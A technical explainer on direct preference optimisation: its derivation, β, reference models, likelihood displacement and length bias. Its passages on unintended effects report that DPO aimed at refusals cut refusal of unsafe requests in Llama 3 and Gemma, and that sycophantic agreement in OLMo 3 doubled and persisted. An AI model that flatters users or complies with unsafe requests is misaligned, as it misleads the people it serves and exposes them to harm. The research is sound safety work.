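# Direct preference optimisation and what later fine-tuning does to the preferences it trains

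## Instruction tuning, preference pairs and later training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to do what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already did. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, soon adopted it. People who download such a model often train it further on their own data, so the preferences it learned from DPO may be gone by the time someone uses it.

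### Learning from good answers

A developer first pretrains a language model by adjusting its weights to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of words of text. The pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it may continue a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into an assistant. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the loss as the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The loss falls as the given answers become more probable. The resulting model is called an instruction-tuned model and is the usual starting point for DPO.

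SFT trains a model only to imitate example answers, so it can't use a judgement that one of two plausible answers is better. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such judgements are also often easier to collect than expert answers. Most people can say which of two summaries they prefer, but fewer can write a good one.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Here are two invented ones.

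| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one. | Great question! It all depends on how you like your eggs. For a soft yolk, aim for seven minutes; for a hard yolk, aim for ten. Enjoy! |
| Should our city close its centre to cars? | Yes. Clean air and safe streets matter more than the convenience of drivers. | No. People should be free to travel as they like, and the shops depend on them. |

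Both answers about the egg give the same times but differ in length and chattiness, so the difference is stylistic. The answers about cars are equally short and blunt, but they take opposite stances and rank health against freedom of movement differently, so the difference is value-laden. As a rough test, a difference is stylistic if an editor could turn one answer into the other without changing what it asserts or recommends. The test is less reliable in borderline cases, such as an answer that politely declines to take a side, which has both a tone and a stance. Real pairs are also rarely this clear-cut. One answer may be longer, better organised and more cautious, and the data don't record which of these qualities made it the preferred answer.

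The comparison carries information that the better answer alone does not. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Olmo 3*, their paper on the OLMo 3 family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Their 7-billion-parameter model had finished SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and coding. More SFT, on answers from the larger model Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. When they instead paired Qwen3 32B's answers with worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained with DPO, the average rose to 72.9.

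In the original recipe, human labellers read both answers and pick one. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released in 2022, is a well-known example. Crowdworkers talked with a language model and chose between two replies at a time, judging helpfulness in one part of the data and harmlessness in the other. UltraFeedback, from 2023, used GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers. GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and users of the dataset turn the scores into pairs. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert credits UltraFeedback with helping to start the DPO era and says that a strong model now labels the preferences in most DPO work.

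Some preference pairs are made without a labeller. For part of the OLMo 3 data, Ettinger and colleagues took the large Qwen model's answer as chosen and the small one's as rejected, without anyone comparing the two. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 such pairs in the set, along with 125,000 based on GPT-4.1's judgements and 10,000 conversations of several turns. A "preference" in this literature can therefore be a difference between two models that nobody has judged. The chosen and rejected answers can also differ in unintended ways, such as length. Before filtering, the chosen answer in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one (a token is a word or part of a word), and the OLMo team had to cap the difference at 100 tokens for the chat portion of the data.

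### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO simplified an older procedure, which Rafailov and colleagues describe in three phases. The first is SFT. In the second, the SFT model writes two answers to each of many prompts, human labellers choose between them, and the developer trains a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a numerical score. The scores have to account for the recorded choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

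$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer.

The third phase is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this tends to go wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and the language model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

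$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this phase, and $\beta$ sets how strongly departures from it are penalised. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the model in training. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If a model moves from an even split between two possible answers to an 80–20 split, its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.19.

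All this requires several networks in memory and a constant supply of newly generated answers, and training is often unstable. DPO keeps the preference pairs and replaces the rest with a single loss, computed on stored pairs, that raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the reference model as the baseline. Lambert recalls that when the paper came out in May 2023, most open models described as aligned had only been through SFT, and that it took researchers until the autumn to find data and settings with which DPO worked well. He now thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can achieve better results. The evidence therefore comes mainly from open models, often small ones.

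### The order of the stages

Ettinger and colleagues trained OLMo 3 Instruct, the family's conversational model, in the sequence most familiar from open models: SFT on 2,152,112 prompts, then DPO on 259,922, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and general chat. In the last stage, a program checks answers where possible, for instance by running the code, and a judge model scores the chat.

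OLMo 3's reinforcement-learning algorithm builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the current model writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer is judged against the group's average reward. If two of eight solutions to a problem are correct, training makes those two more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight are correct, none differs from the average, and OLMo 3's version discards the group. The original GRPO also includes a KL penalty, though developers sometimes switch it off.

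The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 65.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares chat answers with those of a fixed rival, DPO doubled the score from 21.8 to 43.3, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly to 40.9. The team put DPO between the other two stages because of a comparison on the reasoning version of the model, which averaged 71.9 when reinforcement learning directly followed SFT and 74.1 with DPO in between. Each figure comes from one run, so the two-point gap deserves some caution.

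DPO also updates the weights more gently than SFT. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can detect what a model was trained on, ran the same three stages on OLMo 3 with Ai2's data. SFT took two passes through its data at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, and DPO took one pass at $1 \times 10^{-6}$, an eightieth of that rate. The learning rate scales the size of each update to the weights, so later SFT at a rate near $8 \times 10^{-5}$ will take much larger steps than the DPO updates that trained the preferences.

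Other developers order the training stages differently. Apertus 1.5, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS released in 2026, has reinforcement learning before DPO. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe DPO as the stage for general qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. For values, they added a separate, short final stage to the 8-billion-parameter model, in which a judge model comments on answers in light of a published charter. The 70-billion-parameter release skipped this stage, yet preference training alone raised its charter-alignment score by 21.3 points. Its DPO data came from a judge that scored general quality, and nobody had selected the pairs for the charter's values. Part of that gain may reflect better answers overall, but it is a reason not to assume that a preference dataset without an explicit value criterion leaves values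 unchanged.

SFT can also come late. *Limite 1B* (2026) documents a small model with DPO near the start of post-training and two SFT stages after reinforcement learning. Research on what DPO changes depends less on the order of the stages than on access to the checkpoints between them. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses checkpoints that the developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 published from the separate stages, which let outsiders test the same model just before and just after DPO.

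### After release

A model's weights usually receive more training after the developer's last stage. Within a company, training is iterative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which the preference data and reward models keep changing. With open models, outsiders also train the weights, and the developers want them to. Xu and colleagues present Apertus as a foundation on which others build products. Ai2 published every intermediate stage of OLMo 3 because, according to its announcement, quoted by InfoQ (2025), the final result alone lacks the context people need to modify a model.

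Unrelated fine-tuning is later training on data that nobody selected to express or oppose the trained preference. For example, a law firm might train a released model on its contracts, or a hospital on discharge summaries, without any particular view on how the model should answer questions about eggs or cars. This training may still affect the preference by accident, since even contracts have a style. Other users train the model on preferences of their own. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) is an ordinary example. It starts with Dolphin 2.1, a version of Mistral AI's 7-billion-parameter model that an independent group had already fine-tuned, and trains it further with DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback. The paper, from the third group to train the model, mistakenly describes those pairs as human-labelled, when the scores behind them are GPT-4's.

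Many users do reinforcement learning without any preference training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such work, readers start from an instruction-tuned model and usually go straight to tasks where a program can check the outcome. Any preferences the model has by then come from its original developer, and the new rewards may not reinforce them.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so much of this later training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights, trains a pair of thin matrices for each weight matrix to be adapted, and adds their product to the frozen matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The frozen weights keep the changes DPO made, but the model's answers depend on the sum, so freezing the weights does not guarantee that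 the behaviour DPO trained will stay.

### Measuring what remains

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers show some trait before DPO, and 60% after it. A user then trains the model on something else, and the figure falls to 50%. DPO had added 40 percentage points and 30 of them are left, so three quarters of the gain remains. That share is the trait's persistence:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{rate after later training} - \text{rate before DPO}}{\text{rate after DPO} - \text{rate before DPO}} = \frac{50 - 20}{60 - 20} = 0.75$$

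Dividing 50 by 60 would give 83%, but this would attribute to DPO answers that the model was already producing. Persistence can exceed one if later training strengthens the trait, and it drops below zero if the trait ends up rarer than it was at the start. The measure also applies to unwanted traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement with the user in OLMo 3 more than doubled in the DPO stage and persisted through reinforcement learning.

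The ratio is unreliable when DPO changed the trait only slightly. If DPO raised the rate from 20% to 24%, an error of two points in the final measurement changes persistence by 0.5. The later data may also contain examples of the trait, and a comparison model helps to account for this. It is the same instruction-tuned model, given the same later training but no DPO. If its rate rises from 20% to 35%, some of the DPO model's final 50% would probably have come about without DPO, and the lasting effect of DPO is closer to the 15 points between the two models than to the 30 in the formula.

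## What the DPO loss does to a model's probabilities

Like RLHF, DPO aims for a high reward without too much drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that this problem has an exact solution and that a developer can train a model towards it using only stored preference pairs. Their loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each measured relative to the reference model. It doesn't determine how probable either answer becomes, so the preferred answer can end up less likely than it was before training.

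### From a reward to a loss

The RLHF objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. To find the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximise it for a single prompt $x$, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is at its highest, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

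The best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Nobody can compute this optimum directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the formula to express the reward through the model:

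$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the logistic function. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ is then $\sigma(\beta h)$, where

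$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

This $h$ is the log-ratio margin. It measures how much more the chosen answer's log-probability has risen than the rejected one's since the reference model. DPO fits the model to the recorded choices by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

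averaged over all pairs. At the start of training the model and the reference are usually identical, so $h$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

Dropping $Z(x)$ does no harm in theory. Rafailov and colleagues proved that a term added to the reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal model if it depends only on the prompt. The equivalence with RLHF assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers, and it concerns only the optimum, not how training approaches it.

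### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives one of two answers to a contested question, a supportive one 10% of the time and a neutral one 90% of the time. Labellers prefer the supportive answer in nine comparisons out of ten. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is therefore higher by $\log 9$, or about 2.2 points. At the optimum of the DPO loss, the odds of support are the reference model's odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by $9^{1/\beta}$.

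| β | Margin $h$ at the optimum | Support at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 22 | almost 100% |

At β = 1, moving from 10% to 50% support adds 0.88 to the average reward and 0.51 to the KL penalty. Moving to 90% would raise the total gain in reward to 1.76, but the total penalty would also be 1.76, so the reward minus the penalty would be the same as at the start. Halving β halves the penalty for a given KL divergence, and 90% becomes the best choice. At β = 0.1, the penalty is so small that the optimal model gives the neutral answer about once in 390 million attempts.

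DPO doesn't train a model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. The model's output matches the labellers' nine-to-one split only at β = 0.5, and that match is a coincidence. The optimum also depends on the reference model. If the reference model had given the supportive answer 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, the optimum at β = 0.5 would be 7.5% support with the same labels.

### Why training stops short of the optimum

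The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$ sets the strength of this push. At β = 0.1, it starts at 0.05, falls to 0.027 when $h$ reaches 10, and rises to 0.073 if $h$ moves in the wrong direction, to −10. Pairs the model has already separated correctly therefore count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

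In the example, nine labels out of ten push $h$ up and one pushes it down. The average push is $\beta(0.9 - \sigma(\beta h))$, which reaches zero at the optimum, near $h = 22$. At β = 0.1, the push shrinks from 0.04 at the start to 0.017 at $h = 10$ and 0.002 at $h = 20$, so the final approach is very slow. A real run has a limited number of steps, usually at a low learning rate, and must fit tens of thousands of pairs with one set of weights. The run usually ends long before the model reaches a one-in-390-million optimum.

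Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1 and tested it on held-out pairs. The margin $h$ was positive for 71.8% of them, meaning that DPO had raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Yet the model gave the chosen answer the higher probability in only 49.5% of pairs, compared with 43.5% before DPO. Some of that shortfall may come from length, because a longer answer generally has a lower total probability regardless of its quality. Either way, a positive margin doesn't mean that the chosen answer is now more probable than the rejected one, because DPO may only have narrowed the gap between them.

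Unanimous labels create a different problem, because no finite $h$ is optimal. If every labeller prefers support, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. The weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$ shrinks but never reaches zero. The ideal model would never give the neutral answer, whatever the value of β.

This situation is common because most preference datasets record one verdict per pair, which makes each pair unanimous on its own. Disagreement appears only where similar pairs have conflicting labels and the model can't easily tell them apart. There may be little such conflict among the OLMo 3 pairs in which the larger model's answer always counts as chosen. The length of the run, the learning rate and the limits of the network then constrain the model more than the KL penalty does. Liu and colleagues mention a variant called IPO, designed to correct DPO's tendency to neglect the penalty and overfit.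 Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that different preference-optimisation algorithms led to different values even with the same preference data.

### What β does in practice

Researchers describe β in opposite ways. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, writes that a lower β allows more deviation from the reference model, and he chose 0.05 as a more aggressive setting than the usual 0.1. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, treats a higher β as stronger "alignment pressure" and a weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model.

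Plaut's description matches the derivation. The optimal margin is the reward difference divided by β, so a lower β always puts the optimum further from the reference model. But β also multiplies the gradient, and a short run may depend more on the size of its first steps than on a distant optimum. Both effects appear in a simple example with one unanimously labelled pair, assuming that each training step raises $h$ by exactly the weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$.

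| Steps | $h$ at β = 0.1 | $h$ at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 11.0 |

The higher β starts with steps five times as large and leads for almost 200 steps, but its weight falls faster as $h$ grows. At $h = 10$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ for β = 0.1 and $\sigma(-5) = 0.007$ for β = 0.5. Even after multiplying by β, the push is eight times as strong at the lower setting. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes the same pattern, in which a larger β strengthens the update when the margin is negative and tends to weaken it when the margin is positive. More exactly, raising β strengthens the push until $\beta h$ is about 1.3 and weakens it after that.

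The early lead depends on plain gradient descent, which few developers use for language models. AdamW, a more common choice, divides the update to each weight by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Making every gradient five times larger then leaves the steps almost unchanged, so most of the early lead disappears. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ still matters because it differs between pairs. At a high β, training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong, while at a low β it keeps pushing apart pairs that it has already separated. AdamW also enlarges small gradients late in a run, so a high β may slow training less than the table suggests.

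The experiments mostly agree with this. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models at five values of β between 0.1 and 0.005. With a smaller β, more tokens ended up with probabilities very different from the reference model's. Quality on AlpacaEval 2, measured with a correction for length, rose at first and then fell:

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
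| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

They chose each checkpoint by its validation loss, so the runs could differ in length, which makes the comparison less controlled than one with a fixed number of steps. Plaut trained his models at 0.05 and 0.1 with otherwise matching configurations and found slightly larger effects at 0.05.

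Pollanen's runs all lasted 200 steps and used AdamW, at thirteen values of β. For Mistral 7B, the final preference margin was 1.4 at β = 0.0005 and 8.3 at β = 0.1, with a dip in between. Whether this supports the description of a high β as "stronger pressure" depends on how the margin was measured. If the margin is $h$, the model moved further at the highest β than at the lowest. If it is $\beta h$, the quantity inside the loss, then dividing by β gives an $h$ of 2,800 at the lowest β and 83 at the highest, so the model moved less at the highest β. Pollanen also suggests that the pull towards the reference model may dominate at high β and constrain the updates, which is hard to reconcile with calling a high β strong pressure.

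β is therefore best read as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A lower β permits a larger departure and usually produces one, unless the run is very short and the optimiser doesn't rescale the gradients. Changing β between 0.05 and 0.1 can have little effect. The margin $h$ or the KL divergence directly measures how far a model has moved, which can't be inferred from β alone.

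### The reference model as a weight on the data

The reference model appears in the gradient only inside $h$, so it affects only the weight on each pair. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Pre-DPO* and describe the reference model as an adjuster of data weights, whereas developers usually describe it as an anchor. When the model and the reference start out identical, $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is 0.5 for every pair, so early training weights easy pairs and hopeless ones alike.

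Pan and colleagues instead run preference training once, use the resulting model as the new reference, and train the original model again on the same pairs. Suppose the first run raised the margin on one pair to 10 and lowered it to −10 on another. At β = 0.1, the second run begins with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.5 for both, so it gives more weight to pairs the model learned in the first run. In tests on 3-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, scores rose by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

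Sometimes the original instruction-tuned model isn't available, or the pairs come from other models. Rafailov and colleagues recommend making a reference model in these cases by first running SFT on the chosen answers. Using a stronger model from elsewhere as the reference is riskier, since Liu and colleagues found that a stronger reference improved results only when it was similar to the model being trained.

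### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The loss depends only on $h$, the change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 5, $h$ is 10. If the chosen answer's falls by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 12, $h$ is also 10, so the loss is the same.

The two answers in a pair can both lose probability only if some other answer gains it. Suppose that the reference model supports a proposal 10% of the time, stays neutral 80% and opposes it 10%, and that labellers compare only supportive and neutral answers, preferring the supportive ones. After training, the model gives 5% support, 2% neutral and 93% opposition. The odds of support against neutrality have risen twentyfold and the loss has fallen, but support is half as common as before. The pairs contained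 no evidence about opposition, so the loss did nothing to prevent its rise.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen answer's log-probability likelihood displacement, provided that the loss has fallen too. They studied it in the simplest setting they could find. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with one word to say whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred words, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt and repeated this for ten randomly chosen prompts. These are some of the largest average falls during training:

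| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

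The probability of the preferred word fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. Much of this is harmless, since a model that switches from "Yes" to "yes" still agrees. But when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning.

Before each word, the network computes a vector called a hidden embedding, then scores every word by how closely its stored vector matches that embedding. When DPO trains the network to favour "No" over "Never", it shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common.

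In an invented example, each response has two coordinates, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. Let "Yes" be (1, 0), "No" (−1, 0) and "Never" (−1.5, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −1), which points towards more agreement as well as less emphasis. A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −1.75, of "No" by −0.5 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The score of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" has risen relative to both.

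For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). The score is $\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$, where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all tokens of the chosen and the rejected answer. The first term is large when the sums point the same way. To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of it. Training made the chosen answers more probable at low scores and less probable at high scores, and the drop grew with the score without exception. The number of edits separating the two answers didn't predict the effect.

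This can defeat the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two instruction-tuned models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on requests outside the training set. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose.

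The experiment shows that training a model to prefer one refusal over another can make it comply instead. This is worrying for anyone who builds preference pairs by sampling twice from a model that already refuses. The result isn't typical of DPO, though. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so the displacement there is probably benign.

### Where the probability goes

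Ren and Sutherland tracked where the missing probability went in more ordinary training. Each run used 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, and the models had up to 2.8 billion parameters. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of the chosen answers, the rejected answers, rephrasings of both and unrelated text. The chosen answers kept becoming more likely during SFT, but all the measured texts eventually became less likely during DPO. The log-probabilities of the rejected answers fell fastest, and those of the chosen answers fell more slowly than those of their rephrasings.

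In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, DPO made the model much more confident in the tokens it already found most likely, which need not be ones a labeller preferred. They added up the log-probabilities of the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a bigger gain than SFT had produced for the chosen answers themselves, which went from −130 to −90. OLMo 3's DPO stage made only one pass, so the effect there may well be milder.

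They call this the squeezing effect and trace it to the downward push on rejected answers. Pushing down one token raises the other tokens' raw scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the third. After one large step, the probabilities are 95.6%, 4.2% and 0.2%. The second token loses more than half its probability, even though the data did not mark it as rejected.

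If both answers were one word long and training could adjust each word's score freely, the upward push on the chosen word would exactly cancel this side effect. Longer answers soon diverge, so the upward push and the downward push on the rejected answer act in different contexts, and the upward push no longer cancels the side effect. Ren and Sutherland say that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes are present. They predict that squeezing is strongest when the rejected answer was already improbable, which is likely if a human or another model wrote it.

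Their counterintuitive remedy was to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer so unlikely. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3.

Razin and colleagues blame pairs whose answers are too similar, while Ren and Sutherland blame rejected answers that are too unlikely. Both can be right, since a dataset can contain both kinds of pair, but the two problems need different precautions. Two refusals from the same model are similar, and both are likely. A weak model's clumsy answer may be very unlikely and different from the preferred answer, so a filter that removes only similar pairs could let it through.

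More recent work has mostly developed the second explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already has little trouble rejecting. The loss on such a pair is small, but the DPO weight often doesn't shrink enough to stop training from pushing the rejected answer down further. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that this downward push grows fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes using an existing training method that penalises such curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis beyond DPO to GRPO, and uses a score meant to identify harmful tokens before an update.

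DPO often makes chosen answers less likely, but whether it does depends on the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an analysis that relates the average log-ratio between the trained and reference models to a KL divergence, and concludes that chosen answers must always become less likely. It is true that the log-probability can't rise when averaged over answers sampled from the reference model, because the average change is minus a KL divergence. But that average covers all the answers, including those that labellers reject, so chosen answers can still become more likely. In the 10%/90% example at β = 1, the average change is −0.37 while the supportive answer rises from 10% to 50%. Razin and colleagues also measured rising probabilities for chosen answers when the pairs were distinct enough.

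## Changes in style: length, format, tone and variety

Differences in length, use of lists and friendliness of tone recur in preference data on every subject, whereas the fact that makes one answer right often matters for only one prompt. Small stylistic tendencies therefore add up across a dataset, and DPO can exaggerate them. The two answers in common preference pairs also differ little in the values they express, so style makes up even more of what a model learns from them.

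### How a tendency becomes a habit

If labellers judge 100 pairs only on accuracy, the chosen answer may still happen to be longer in 70 pairs and shorter in 30. Each chosen answer gets a different fact right, such as the boiling time for an egg or the date of a battle. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, leaving out the common factor β. The fact about eggs appears in one pair, so it gets a push of 0.5. Length gets 70 such pushes towards longer answers and 30 towards shorter ones, a net push of 20, which is 40 times as strong. Real data is less extreme because some features of good answers, such as sticking to the question, also recur across pairs.

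Suppose training can change only the odds of a long answer against a short one, and let θ be the change in the log-odds. The margin $h$ is θ when the chosen answer is longer and −θ when it is shorter. The average push is then $\beta(0.7 - \sigma(\beta\theta))$, which reaches zero at $\theta = 0.85/\beta$.

| β | Increase in the odds of a long answer | Long answers, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
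| 1 | 2.3 times | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 times | 84% |
| 0.1 | 4,800 times | 99.98% |

At β = 1, the model gives long answers 70% of the time, as in the data. At the more usual 0.1, it gives them almost always. Learning the real reason for each choice would reduce this effect a little, because the 30 pairs that favour short answers would then keep more of their weight than the other 70. But the odds of a long answer at β = 0.1 would still rise about 70-fold, giving nearly 99% long answers. Real runs stop well short of these optima, but training pushes the model towards them from the first step.

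### Length

Labellers tend to choose longer answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared several preference datasets in *From Lists to Emojis*. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. When GPT-4 was the judge on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. The gap was smaller in UltraFeedback, at 198 against 175, perhaps because GPT-4 scored four qualities there instead of giving one overall verdict.

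A much smaller difference in length is enough to change a model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH-RLHF dialogues and on human-judged summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers averaged only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β produced longer answers, as the table above would suggest.

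Park and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta h + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and α sets the penalty per token. The term attributes part of the labeller's choice to length. With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and one that is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. If the two answers in every pair of the 100-pair example differed by 100 tokens, the net push on length would go from 20 to −3.

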